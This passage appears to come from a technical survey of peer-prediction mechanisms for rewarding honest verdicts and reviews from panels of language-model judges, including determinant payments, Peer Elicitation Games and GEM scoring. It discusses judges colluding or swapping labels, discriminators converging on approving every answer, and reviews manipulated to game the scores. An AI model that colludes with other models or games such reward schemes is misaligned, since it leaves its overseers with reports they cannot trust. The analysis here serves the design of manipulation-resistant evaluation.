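The guarantee requires a very large number of participants, which *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) lists among the method's main weaknesses. In a panel of twelve models, each report moves the actual share by about eight percentage points, so a judge's report noticeably affects the share used to score it. The formula also fails if one judge predicts that nobody will say "flawed" and somebody does, because the geometric average of the predictions is then zero and the score for "flawed" is infinite.

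Later versions work with smaller groups but have other restrictions. Kong and Schoenebeck describe one that handles only two possible signals. Another allows more signals but requires each participant to believe that others are more likely to receive a signal if the participant has received it too.

Besides judging the answer, participants have to estimate how often other judges would report a flaw. A model might be good at finding errors in a proof but bad at estimating how many other models would find them. Some other mechanisms avoid asking for predictions by giving the judges many similar questions.

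### Judges who swap the labels

Bayesian Truth Serum doesn't distinguish honest judges from judges who have all agreed to call flawed answers "good" and good ones "flawed". If they also swap their predictions of how many judges will choose each label, the actual and predicted shares for "good" become those for "flawed" and vice versa, so each judge gets exactly the same score as for honest reporting.

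Kong and Schoenebeck prove that every mechanism that doesn't know the prior has a form of this problem. They call such an arrangement a permutation equilibrium. With more than two signals, the judges can agree on any relabelling that gives each signal its own label.

The proof compares two situations. In the first, judges see a flaw in 17% of answers, as in the example. In the second, the probabilities are reversed, so they see a flaw in 83%. Honest judges in the first situation send the same reports as judges in the second who swap the labels. If rewards depend only on the reports, both groups must get the same reward, a. Judges who swap in the first situation and honest judges in the second must also get the same reward, b. Honesty is rewarded strictly more than swapping in the first situation only if a is larger than b, and in the second only if b is larger than a. Both can't be true,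 so in at least one situation swapping is rewarded at least as much as honesty.

Knowing the prior can break this symmetry. Under the original method, if all the other judges swap the labels, a judge who has seen a flaw expects 0.549 points for swapping too and 0.735 for saying "flawed", so swapping is not an equilibrium in the example. A few answers of known quality would also expose the swap, even if there were far too few to grade each judge individually.

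Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky because it requires extreme coordination, so they aim for the next best guarantee, that honesty earns a higher reward than any strategy except relabelling. Their Disagreement Mechanism collects a report and a prediction from each judge, as Bayesian Truth Serum does, and works with small groups of judges. It rewards judges individually for agreeing, but it also raises the judges' total reward when those with different signals make different predictions.

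This discourages collusion because judges who coordinate their reports make predictions that differ less. In the example, honest judges predict 43% or 12%, depending on what they saw. The distance between these predictions is 0.132 by the Hellinger divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If every judge conceals half the flaws it sees, the predictions become 21% and 6%, and the distance falls to 0.056. If every judge always says "good", the distance is zero. If every judge swaps the labels, the distance stays at 0.132.

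Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, with more than three judges, honest judges earn strictly higher rewards than they would in any other equilibrium where all judges use the same strategy, except those where they all relabel their honest answers in the same way. Judges can earn more in equilibria where they use different strategies, but the possible gain approaches zero as the number of judges grows.

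### What people do when paid this way

The theorems don't establish which equilibrium people will choose. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The main experiment had 1,988 players and 861 games.

The players imagined themselves as children collecting sweets on Halloween. The group visited one of two types of house, each equally likely. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time. Otherwise, both gave gummy bears. Each child secretly received one sweet and told a clown it was one kind or the other. The clown paid each child based on all the children's claims. The players knew all the probabilities, so the experiment guaranteed a common prior. The instructions made clear that either claim was acceptable.

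Most games lasted 20 rounds. Players couldn't talk to one another, but they saw a summary of the claims from earlier rounds. They received $1.00 for taking part and a bonus equal to their average reward, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50.

The researchers used payment rules from Jurca and Faltings, who had generalised the original method to counter collusion. The first two rules compared each player's claim with that of one other player. The third and fourth compared it with the claims of all three others in the group, and paid most for agreeing with the majority but not with everyone. The table shows the expected reward per round when everyone is honest, the reward when everyone makes the same claim, and how many games ended in each pattern.

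| Payment rule | Reward if all are honest | Reward if all claim the same | Games ending in honesty | Games ending with all claiming the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Agreeing on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 5% | About 46% on M&M's |
| 2. Agreeing on either pays equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | Under 4% | 36% on gummy bears |
| 3. Identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | None | Not an equilibrium |
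| 4. Identical claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | None | Under 2% |

Under the first rule, only 8% of games began with every player claiming M&M's, so many groups found the best-paid equilibrium during play, without communicating. The second rule made the two kinds of claim equally profitable, in the hope that players would not know which to choose. Many settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets. Several players said in the exit survey that this was deliberate.

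The third and fourth rules stopped most players from settling on a single claim, but didn't make them honest. Under the third, more than half used a strategy close to random, perhaps because the rule was hard to understand. Under the fourth, honesty paid more than three times as much as identical claims, yet 26% of players were always claiming M&M's by the end. So making honesty the better-paid equilibrium was not enough to bring players to it.

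In a fifth condition, each player received a fixed $0.90 per round whatever they claimed. Two-thirds of the players told the truth in every round, compared with about 15% under the first rule, 20% under the third and 16% under the fourth. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where telling the truth takes about as much effort as acting strategically.

Players in the fifth condition were also alone and saw nobody else's claims. The comparison therefore shows how people behave when there is no game to play, but it can't separate the effect of fixed pay from the effect of having no one to coordinate with. Kong and colleagues add that reporting a sweet takes almost no effort, and that the players learned the payoffs but were never told that honesty was an equilibrium. An organiser who wanted honest reports would have good reason to tell them. Fixed pay also gives participants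 no reason to do difficult work carefully, which matters much more for finding a subtle error than for naming a sweet.

Gao and colleagues also describe a more encouraging experiment, in which John and others (2012) used Bayesian Truth Serum in an anonymous survey that asked psychologists whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. Those in the truth-serum group admitted to more of them than those in the control group. The true rates were unknown, but people rarely have a reason to confess to misconduct they haven't committed, so the higher rate probably reflects more honesty.

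## Can a panel of models be rewarded for honest yes-or-no verdicts?

Bayesian Truth Serum uses judges' predictions because a single question reveals little about how their verdicts are related. If the judges answer many similar questions, the designer can observe that relationship directly. Honest judges agree more often about the same answer than about two different answers, because only in the first case have they read the same thing. Two judges who always say "good" agree equally often in both cases, so a mechanism that rewards the difference between the two rates of agreement gives them nothing.

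Dasgupta and Ghosh turned this idea into a reward in 2013. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works. The designer secretly picks one answer that both judges have read and gives a judge one point if their verdicts on it match. The judge loses a point if its verdict on a second answer matches its peer's verdict on a third.

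In the earlier example, each judge sees a flaw in 17% of answers. Both see one in 7.3% of answers and neither does in 73.3%, so honest judges agree about the same answer 80.6% of the time. Their verdicts on two different answers match 71.8% of the time (0.17² + 0.83²), so each judge earns the difference between these rates, 0.088 points on average. If both always say "good", the bonus and the penalty cancel. A judge that always says "good" when paired with an honest peer also averages zero, since it gains a point 83% of the time and loses one just as often.

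This also solves the problem that rare flaws caused for output agreement. When a judge has seen a flaw, the probability that its peer reports one is 43% for this answer and 17% for another. Saying "flawed" therefore earns an expected bonus of 0.43 points and an expected penalty of 0.17, a net gain of 0.26. Saying "good" earns an expected bonus of 0.57 and an expected penalty of 0.83, a net loss of 0.26.

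With two judges and three answers, no pair of strategies earns a higher reward than honesty, and the only other pair that earns as much is both judges swapping "yes" and "no". This result requires yes-or-no verdicts and judges whose signals are positively correlated.

### When there are more than two verdicts

Paying only for exact matches can fail when judges use a longer scale. Suppose two judges grade answers as poor, good or excellent, and their honest grades occur together with these frequencies:

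| First judge | Second: poor | Second: good | Second: excellent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Good | 5% | 13% | 12% |
| Excellent | 5% | 12% | 13% |

Two honest judges give matching grades 56% of the time on the same answer and 34% of the time on different answers, so they earn the difference, 0.22 points. If both call every excellent answer "good", the figures rise to 80% and 52% and they earn 0.28 points, so they score higher by dropping the distinction between excellent and good answers than by reporting it.

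Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement mechanism rewards any pair of grades that occurs together more often than by chance. Here "good" and "excellent" are such a pair, because they occur together 12% of the time, compared with 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% by chance. When that pair counts as agreement, honest grading also earns 0.28 points, so merging the two grades brings no advantage. The designer has to know which pairs are positively correlated, but not the probabilities.

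Honesty and merging tie in this example because the mechanism rewards "good" and "excellent" identically. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the general condition: honesty is strictly best if no two grades have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. Shnayder and colleagues accept such ties. They require that no strategy earns a higher reward than honesty and that a judge who never reads the answers earns strictly less, a property they call informed truthfulness. The extra generality matters in practice, since peer grades from a large online-course platform did not meet the condition that exact matching needs. They also offer a version that learns the correlations from the reports, but its guarantee is only approximate when the number of questions is limited.

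### Paying for shared information

In 2016, Kong and Schoenebeck proposed a common framework for these rewards, in which each judge's reward is the mutual information between its reports and a peer's. Distorting a report can't add information, so honesty is the best choice whatever the peer does, as long as the judges don't communicate.

But nobody knows the true probabilities, and estimates of mutual information from a few questions are far too high. Two judges who toss coins share no information. Yet if each gives four verdicts and the designer calculates the mutual information from the observed frequencies, the result averages about 0.24 bits, almost as high as the 0.28 bits that two judges with balanced verdicts and 80% agreement actually share. According to *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026), no formula can remove this error exactly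 with a fixed number of questions, because mutual information is not a polynomial in the probabilities.

### The determinant payment

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, replaced Shannon's measure with one that a few questions can estimate without bias. For two judges with yes-or-no verdicts, it is the determinant of the table of joint probabilities:

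D = P(both "flawed") × P(both "good") − P(only the first "flawed") × P(only the second "flawed")

The determinant is zero if the verdicts are independent. In the flaw example it is 0.073 × 0.733 − 0.097 × 0.097, or about 0.044.

Suppose a judge changes a share a of its "flawed" verdicts to "good", and a share b of its "good" verdicts to "flawed". The new table is the old one multiplied by the matrix of these changes. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so D becomes (1 − a − b) × D. The factor 1 − a − b lies between −1 and 1, and it leaves the absolute value of D unchanged only if the judge reports every verdict honestly or reverses every one. It is 0.5 if the judge changes half its "flawed" verdicts to "good" and leaves the others as they are, 0.8 if it reverses one verdict in ten at random, and zero if it always says "good".

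The designer estimates D by counting the pairs of verdicts in a 2 by 2 table and taking its determinant. A payment based on one table would penalize a judge whose signals run opposite to its peer's, because the determinant would be negative. Squaring the determinant would remove the sign, but it would also pay judges who answer at random more than zero on average. Kong splits the questions into two halves, makes a table for each, and multiplies the two determinants. Chance errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel out on average in the product.

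In this example, there are eight answers, four in each half. A peer calls two answers in each half "flawed" and two "good", and the judge privately reaches the same conclusions. Each bracket in the table lists the judge's "flawed" verdicts, then its "good" verdicts after the semicolon, with both groups split by the peer's verdict.

| Judge's strategy | Counts in each half | Determinant | Payment |
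| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | (2, 0; 0, 2) | 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Always "good" | (0, 0; 2, 2) | 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Reverses every verdict | (0, 2; 2, 0) | −4 | −4 × −4 = 16 |

Reversal earns as much as honesty, as it must under any mechanism without a known prior.

The determinant for four pairs of verdicts averages 12 × D, because there are 4 × 3 ways to pick two different questions in order. The expected payment for eight answers is therefore (12 × D)². In the flaw example, this payment is about 0.28 when both judges are honest and a quarter of that when one judge conceals half the flaws it sees.

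The payment is right on average but unreliable in any one batch. Flaws are rare in the example, so a batch of four answers often contains none that either judge notices. Only about 11% of batches give a payment other than zero, some of those payments are negative, and the standard deviation is about 1.9. Even the average over 100 batches would have a standard error of 0.19, which is large compared with the expected value of 0.28.

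#### What the guarantee assumes

Kong proves that honesty maximises a judge's expected payment whatever strategies the others use. The proof needs only two judges and twice as many questions as there are possible verdicts, which means four questions for yes-or-no verdicts. The judges may have different priors about how often flaws occur, as long as they all regard the questions as similar draws from the same source.

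If every peer gives constant verdicts, every strategy earns a reward of zero, so honesty does no better than any other strategy. For honesty to beat every strategy except consistently swapping yes and no, at least one honest peer must have signals correlated with the judge's own. Kong also assumes that forming a judgment takes no effort, because no reward of this kind can motivate a judge to make an effort if its peers make none.

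The judge must also use the same strategy for every question and have no contact with the other judges. Otherwise, two judges could agree to call odd-numbered answers "flawed" and even-numbered ones "good". With four consecutive answers in each half, they would earn the full 16 points without reading any answers. Kong prevents this by giving each judge the questions in a separate random order.

#### Finding the better judges

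The same payment can rank judges without an answer key. Suppose at least three judges are informative and their verdicts are independent for answers of the same true quality. Kong shows that the difference between two judges' expected payments is then proportional to the difference in how closely their verdicts track the truth. PRE, the panel with a qualifying test, needed human labels to rank its judges.

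*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* similarly uses an adapted multi-task mechanism to decide which sources a summary should rely on. The system breaks a draft summary into single claims, finds each source's stance on every claim, and scores the sources for informative agreement. It then drops the unreliable sources and rewrites the summary.

### The consensus game

Rewarding language models for agreement can raise accuracy even if it doesn't guarantee honesty. A model may reject its own answer to a question when asked whether that answer is correct. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reconciles the two responses by having the model play a game with itself.

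A fair coin flip decides whether one copy, the generator, is told to give a correct or an incorrect answer. It picks an answer from a list of candidates. The other copy, the discriminator, sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator had. Both earn a point if the guess is right.

The payoff alone does not favor true answers. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator could answer "Nairobi" when told to be correct and "Honolulu" when told to be incorrect. If the discriminator judges "Nairobi" correct and "Honolulu" incorrect, both earn the maximum payoff and neither can gain by changing. Jacob and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the language model's initial probabilities. Those probabilities are the method's only source of information about the truth, so it depends on them favoring correct answers.

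On the harder set of science questions from the ARC benchmark, LLaMA-13B scored 51.9% when it chose the answer it was most likely to write, and 48.5% when it chose the answer it was most likely to call correct. After the game, the discriminator scored 61.4%. On MMLU, however, LLaMA-7B's discriminator scored 40.4% before the game and 39.9% after it.

### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, object that a discriminator in the consensus game can earn more by endorsing a wrong answer than by rejecting it. They use several discriminators, built from different models, and pay each one according to the other discriminators' verdicts. The procedure has five steps:

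1. The generator receives a question, with an instruction to answer correctly or incorrectly, and writes an answer.
2. Each discriminator separately marks the answer correct or incorrect.
3. After a batch of questions, the system splits the batch in two and calculates Kong's determinant payment for every pair of discriminators. Each one receives the sum over its peers.
4. Each discriminator's probabilities shift towards the verdicts that would have raised its payment.
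5. The majority verdict becomes the label for the answer. The generator earns a reward if this label matches its original instruction, and its probabilities shift too.

The shift follows a rule called online mirror descent. It multiplies the probability of each verdict by e raised to the power of the learning rate times the gradient, then rescales the results to add to 1. The gradient is how fast the expected payment rises with that verdict's probability. Suppose a discriminator gives "correct" a probability of 60%, the gradient is 2 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and the learning rate is 0.1. The 0.60 grows to about 0.73 and the 0.40 stays the same, so the probability of "correct" is about 65% after rescaling. Chen and colleagues describe the method as training-free because the system adjusts probabilities extracted from the models beforehand and doesn't fine-tune the models.

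Under the determinant payment, a model gains nothing by always giving the same verdict, as it could if it were rewarded simply for agreeing with the others. But the generator is still rewarded for matching the majority, even when the majority is wrong.

#### The theorems

Chen and colleagues take their result on honesty from Kong. With at least two discriminators and four questions per round, honest reporting maximises a discriminator's expected payment whatever the others do. They repeat Kong's assumptions that the questions are similar and that each discriminator uses one strategy throughout. They also assume that the discriminators' signals are independent once the truth is fixed, because the models run separately, but models that run separately can still make the same mistakes.

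Another theorem bounds regret, the gap between the reward a judge earns and what the best fixed policy would have earned in hindsight. Total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so running a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on average regret per round to a tenth. The last theorem states that the policies themselves, not just their averages, converge to a unique honest equilibrium if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

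These two theorems apply only close to a truthful reference policy. Chen and colleagues suggest starting each judge from a model fine-tuned to be truthful and limiting how far it may move from that starting point. The guarantee therefore assumes that the judges are already nearly truthful. The truthful equilibrium can be unique only within this range, because the judges are also in equilibrium if they all reverse their verdicts or all always say "correct".

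The regret theorem assumes that the expected payment is concave, meaning that each equal step further from honesty lowers it by at least as much as the last. The determinant payment violates this assumption even near honesty. A judge that reverses a share e of its verdicts at random expects (1 − 2e)² of the honest payment, which is 81% at e = 5%, 64% at 10% and 49% at 15%. The successive losses therefore shrink from 19 percentage points to 17 and then 15. A judge that reverses fewer than half its verdicts still gains by moving towards honesty, and the process may well converge on honesty, but these proofs don't establish that it will.

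#### What the experiments found

The three discriminators were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek's 7B chat model, and a 7B Qwen model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was also the generator. The discriminators played ten rounds on eight questions at a time, with a fixed learning rate of 0.1. Chen and colleagues tested the method on both parts of ARC, on MMLU, and on GPQA, a set of 448 very hard science questions.

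They compared it with four other ways of choosing answers. The first picks the answer a model is most likely to write, the second picks the answer it is most likely to call correct, the third multiplies those two probabilities, and the fourth is the consensus game. The three models voted on the final answer in every case. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the models' plain verdicts as the starting point.

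| | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single discriminator, before | 90.4 | 82.9 | 62.7 | 17.4 |
| Majority vote, before | 84.2 | 70.7 | 50.8 | 9.2 |
| Consensus game, majority vote | 88.6 | 77.5 | 59.7 | 16.5 |
| Best of the four baselines, majority vote | 88.6 | 78.0 | 60.0 | 18.1 |
| Best single discriminator, after | 91.7 | 86.2 | 69.0 | 23.7 |
| Majority vote, after | 91.8 | 87.0 | 70.7 | 22.5 |

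Peer Elicitation Games beat the best voted baseline by 9 points on ARC-Challenge and nearly 11 on MMLU. Much of this gap exists because two weak discriminators were outvoting a strong one. Before the game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone beat every voted baseline on both ARC sets and on MMLU. Compared with the best single discriminator, the method gained 1.4 points on ARC-Easy, 4.1 on ARC-Challenge, 8.0 on MMLU and 5.1 on GPQA. (Chen and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the weakest model at the start and the most accurate afterwards. Their own figures show it as the strongest at the start on three of the four sets, and the weakest of the three afterwards on the same sets.)

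The GPQA result is hard to count as a success, because every figure in that column is below the roughly 25% that guessing would score on four-option questions. The comparisons with much larger models are also less impressive than they look. The method scored 87% on ARC-Challenge, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already scored 83% by itself. The 56% that Chen and colleagues quote for comparison is from LLaMA-65B, an older model.

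### Does the payment explain the gain?

Majority voting contributed little. All the baselines used it too, and after the game it scored less than 2 points above the best single discriminator on every dataset, and below it on GPQA. Nearly all the improvement came earlier, when the discriminators updated their probabilities.

DeepSeek's chat model rose from 59.8% to 86.0% on ARC-Challenge, and honesty is unlikely to explain such a large change. A judge that faithfully reports the same conclusions stays as accurate as it was. Either the model's initial verdicts badly misrepresented its own assessment, or it took on information from its peers. Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe models learning to align with their peers' confident, truthful signals.

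Kong's theorem doesn't cover learning from peers, though such learning may be useful. Suppose two judges agree about three of the four answers in each half, with counts of (2, 0; 1, 1). Each determinant is 2 and the payment is 4. If one judge changes its one differing verdict in each half to match the other's, the counts become (2, 0; 0, 2) and the payment rises to 16. Under Kong's rules a judge can't do this, because it never learns which verdicts to change. Here each question has its own probability, and a judge can learn which verdicts to change from ten rounds of payments on the same eight questions. The update can then reward a judge for abandoning its own signal.

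Separating the effect of the determinant from the effect of copying would require an ablation, which removes one component and keeps the rest. The obvious one would run the same updates with a plain reward for agreement. Another would skip the game and average the three models' initial probabilities, so a confident judge could outweigh two hesitant ones. Chen and colleagues report neither. The consensus-game baseline can't separate the two effects because it changes both the reward and the partner. In that game, each discriminator plays with a generator and learns nothing from the other discriminators.

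Chen and colleagues ran one ablation, varying the batch size from 4 to 15 questions. As batches grew, accuracy stayed fairly stable on ARC-Easy and declined slightly on the other sets. Larger batches should make the determinant payment less noisy, so this is weak evidence against the payment being the main source of the gain. They suggest that larger batches mixed less similar questions, which would also explain the decline.

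An example in the paper's appendix raises a more basic doubt. It gives three discriminators' verdicts on eight ARC-Challenge questions before and after the game. Afterwards, two of them approved all eight of the generator's answers and the third approved five. The majority therefore approved every answer, and it was right on six questions, up from five, because six of the answers were correct. On a question about what cracks the ice on Jupiter's moon Europa, the majority rightly rejected the generator's answer before the game, but all three discriminators accepted it afterwards. Every pair of discriminators now included at least one that approved every answer, so every determinant was zero and none of the discriminators would receive any reward, however the eight questions were split.

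Eight questions are too few to show that the same thing happened across whole datasets. But if the reported accuracy counts verdicts on the generator's answers, discriminators that learned to approve everything would all match the generator's accuracy. The three discriminators finished within about a point of one another on both ARC sets and on MMLU. Their scores would also be this close if they had converged on better verdicts. The results tables leave out the generator's accuracy, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

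## How can written feedback be scored against a peer's?

Payments for yes-or-no verdicts are based on how often two judges' reports match. This fails for written reviews because two reviewers almost never write the same sentence. Kong's determinant payment needs twice as many questions as there are possible verdicts, and a 100-token text drawn from a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 10^470 possible versions. The original peer-prediction method needs the probability of each possible peer report given each possible report by the reviewer, and no archive of past reviews could be large enough to estimate those probabilities.

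Asking for grades alone would let the designer go back to the earlier mechanisms, but it would leave out what is usually the useful part of a review. An author can't learn from a grade of 4 out of 10 which step of a proof fails.

A language model can supply the missing probabilities because it assigns a probability to any text, including text that nobody has written before.

### Probabilities from a language model

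A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole review is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. To measure how much your review reveals about a peer's, the designer calculates the probability of the peer's review twice, once with your review in the prompt and once without it. The designer feeds the model the peer's actual review and reads off each token's probability, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

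Suppose the peer "criticizes missing baselines", meaning that the paper leaves out comparisons with older methods. Your review complained that the paper tests its method against nothing else. With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the calculation looks like this:

| Word in the peer's review | Probability without your review | Probability with your review | Gain in log-probability |
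| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| criticizes | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| missing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| baselines | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The total gain is the pointwise mutual information between the two reviews, here with natural logarithms. A full review has many more tokens and therefore a much lower probability. If the peer's review has a log-probability of −42 alone and −35 after the model has read yours, you score 7. The model then considers the peer's review about 1,100 times as likely as before. (In the bits of the earlier examples, a score of 7 is about 10.)

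The logarithmic scoring rule suits text because it depends only on the probability of the review the peer wrote. With more than two outcomes, the quadratic rule also depends on the squared probabilities of all the other outcomes, and there are too many possible reviews to add these up.

### Paying reviewers for predicting each other

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended peer prediction to text in this way. Its Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) scores a reviewer by the log-probability the language model assigns to a peer's review after reading the reviewer's own, which is −35 in the example. Subtracting −42, the log-probability before the model read the reviewer's own review, would make the score easier to interpret but wouldn't change incentives, because the reviewer can't influence that number.

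Applying the payment to raw text would also reward shared style, such as a habit of writing in bullet points. Lu and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite and summarise every review before scoring. When they skipped this step, GPPM failed to penalise reviews written by GPT-4.

The rewriting can be drastic. Under a later prompt by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o puts each judgment on its own line, starts it with a phrase such as "The reviewer appreciates" or "The reviewer criticizes", and leaves out details of the paper's topic, methods and findings. This removes style but also precision. If a reviewer shows that the third lemma divides by zero, the result may be "The reviewer criticizes the proof", just as it would be for a vague complaint.

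#### Taking out what the abstract reveals

Rewriting doesn't remove everything a reviewer can learn without effort. The abstract alone may suggest that a paper is theoretical, and reviewers of theoretical papers often ask for more experiments. The second payment, the Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism (GSPPM), therefore gives the language model a synopsis, such as the abstract, before it predicts the peer's review. A reviewer then earns nothing extra for information already in the synopsis.

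The table extends the example to a careless reviewer who reads only the abstract. The figures are again invented.

| What the model has read | Log-probability without the abstract | Gain | Log-probability with the abstract | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | −42 | | −38 | |
| Careless review | −38 | 4 | −38 | 0 |
| Careful review | −35 | 7 | −34 | 4 |

The careless reviewer earns more than half of the careful one's gain without the abstract, and nothing with it. Including the abstract also widens the gap between them from 3 to 4, because the careful reviewer no longer loses points for not repeating everything in it.

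#### An approximate guarantee

Lu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an approximate equilibrium, with an error term that depends on how well the language model predicts. If the model's probabilities were correct, an honest review would have the highest expected score against an honest peer, because the logarithmic rule is proper. A real model's errors lower the honest reviewer's expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the logarithm of the true probability exceeds the logarithm of the model's. If this divergence is never more than ε, a reviewer can gain at most ε by lying, because no other report can have a higher expected score than honesty would with perfect predictions.

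The same bound applies to effort. Suppose that, with perfect predictions, careful reading would raise the expected payment by 3. If ε is 1, the careful reviewer still earns at least 2 more than the careless one. If ε is 4, the careless reviewer could earn more. Multiplying the payments can make careful reading worth the effort, but it doesn't offset the prediction error, because it multiplies ε too.

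#### Tests on conference papers and restaurants

Lu and colleagues tested both payments on 2020 reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR, which publishes its reviews on OpenReview. On average, both payments separated three levels of quality, with human reviews scoring highest, GPT-4's next and GPT-3.5's lowest. GSPPM penalised the machine-written reviews more effectively than GPPM. The researchers also tested how the scores responded to deliberately degraded reviews from ICLR and the business-review site Yelp, though they ran only GPPM on the Yelp reviews.

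A machine-written review scores lower when it is less useful for predicting what a human reviewer wrote. This could happen because the review is empty or because it raises sound points that human reviewers tend to overlook. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, so the size of their penalty doesn't indicate how a current model would score.

### From a payment to a measure of quality

Four of the five authors of that study also wrote the paper by Xu and colleagues, which turns the payment into a way of evaluating the reviews themselves. Their measure is the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM), and GEM-S is the version with a synopsis:

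GEM = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

GEM-S = log P(y | x, s) − log P(y | s)

Here x is the review under evaluation, y is a peer's review of the same paper, and s is the synopsis, with both reviews rewritten as before. The subtraction matters now because it separates how much x helps predict y from how predictable y was without x. Averaged over many papers, the score estimates the mutual information between the two reviewers.

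The peer's review doesn't have to be correct or even good. Xu and colleagues justify this with an idea from the statistician David Blackwell. One reviewer is less informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if someone could produce the first one's reviews from the second one's by deleting or garbling things, without looking at the papers. As the number of papers grows, the more informative reviewer's average GEM score is at least as high as the other's, minus the prediction error ε. (The proposition states the divergence in the opposite direction from the one its proof uses. The two directions generally differ, and the proof needs the one described above.)

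Blackwell's order leaves many reviewers unranked. If one finds errors in proofs and another finds errors in experiments, neither could produce the other's reviews by deletion, so the proposition doesn't determine which should score higher. GEM will give higher scores for whichever kind of error the peers mention more. The theory also assumes that the two reviewers' texts are independent for any given paper, which rules out copying between them.

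#### Agreement with an instructor

The closest thing to a check against human judgment used data from a graduate machine learning course, in which students had written about 180 reviews of 30 project proposals and an instructor had graded the reviews A, B or C. Xu and colleagues scored each review by its average GEM against the other reviews of the same proposal, using probabilities from a small model, Llama-3.1 8B.

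GPT-4o served as an LLM judge for comparison. It read the proposal and the review and gave a mark from 0 to 10 for understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. Its marks had a Spearman correlation of 0.537 with the instructor's grades, compared with 0.479 for GEM-S, 0.431 for GEM and 0.300 for GEM without the rewriting. The best of the older metrics reached only 0.164, and ROUGE-L, which measures matching sequences of words, had a correlation of −0.244.

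With about 180 reviews, the 95% confidence interval for GEM-S runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.59, so the examiner's lead is uncertain. Still, a correlation near 0.5 means many reviews are misgraded, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer GEM over asking GPT-4o when nobody is trying to manipulate the scores.

### Shortened, invented and padded reviews

Xu and colleagues then altered reviews on purpose. They took 300 papers from ICLR 2023 and three human reviews of each, one to alter and two to serve as peers. Three of the alterations removed information:

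- They deleted every other sentence.
- They deleted every other sentence and had GPT-4o fill the gaps with sentences that added little.
- They replaced the review with one that Claude 3 Sonnet had made up from the abstract.

Other alterations left the review's substance unchanged. In some, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 rephrased the review. In others, the researchers padded each section with stock sentences about what it would discuss and added a one-line summary of the review's main points.

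The table shows how much each average score changed, in standard deviations of the scores. A good measure's average score should drop in the first three rows and should not rise in the last three.

| Alteration | GPT-4o examiner | GEM | GEM-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the sentences deleted | −1.290 | −0.401 | −0.409 |
| Deleted sentences replaced with filler | −0.417 | −0.308 | −0.206 |
| Made up from the abstract | +0.715 | −0.191 | −0.566 |
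| Rephrased by GPT-4o | +0.187 | −0.058 | −0.046 |
| Rephrased by Llama 3.1 | +0.104 | −0.107 | −0.114 |
| Padded | +0.105 | −0.063 | −0.070 |

The third row is the strongest evidence against the examiner, which had the full paper but still gave higher scores to reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract. GEM and GEM-S both lowered their scores for these reviews. GEM-S did so three times as strongly, which shows how much conditioning on the abstract helps.

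The examiner was far better at detecting that half of a review was missing, and GEM's scores changed little by comparison. If GEM's scores are roughly normally distributed, a random intact review would outscore a random half-deleted one only about 61% of the time. GEM can therefore compare two reviewers over hundreds of papers, but it is a poor guide to the quality of a single review.

GPT-4o seems to give higher marks to fluent machine prose in general, not just its own. In the first experiment, its marks rose more for its own rephrasing than for Llama's, a possible sign of self-preference. When Xu and colleagues repeated the exercise with Yelp reviews of 300 restaurants, the marks rose by 0.300 for GPT-4o's rephrasing and 0.453 for Llama's.

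On Yelp, rephrasing left GEM and GEM-S almost unchanged. Swapping in a review of a different restaurant lowered the examiner's marks by 0.204, GEM by 0.516 and GEM-S by 0.283. GEM-S probably fell less than GEM because the synopsis, here the restaurant's category, already identified the place as, say, a pizzeria, so the original review got no credit for revealing that.

#### What the resistance depends on

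GEM resists padding largely because the rewriting step removes it before GEM calculates any probabilities. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama-3.2 90B for this step, padding raised the GEM score by 0.138 and Llama's rephrasing raised it by 0.124. Both increases are slightly larger than the examiner's, and GEM-S rose too. The correlation between GEM and the instructor's grades fell from about 0.43 to 0.274. Xu and colleagues expect stronger models to rewrite better and make GEM harder to manipulate. This is plausible, but it means that GEM's resistance depends on the rewriting model, so each user has to test it.

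These manipulations were also mild. Nobody searched for the text that would raise GEM the most, as reinforcement learning on the score would do.

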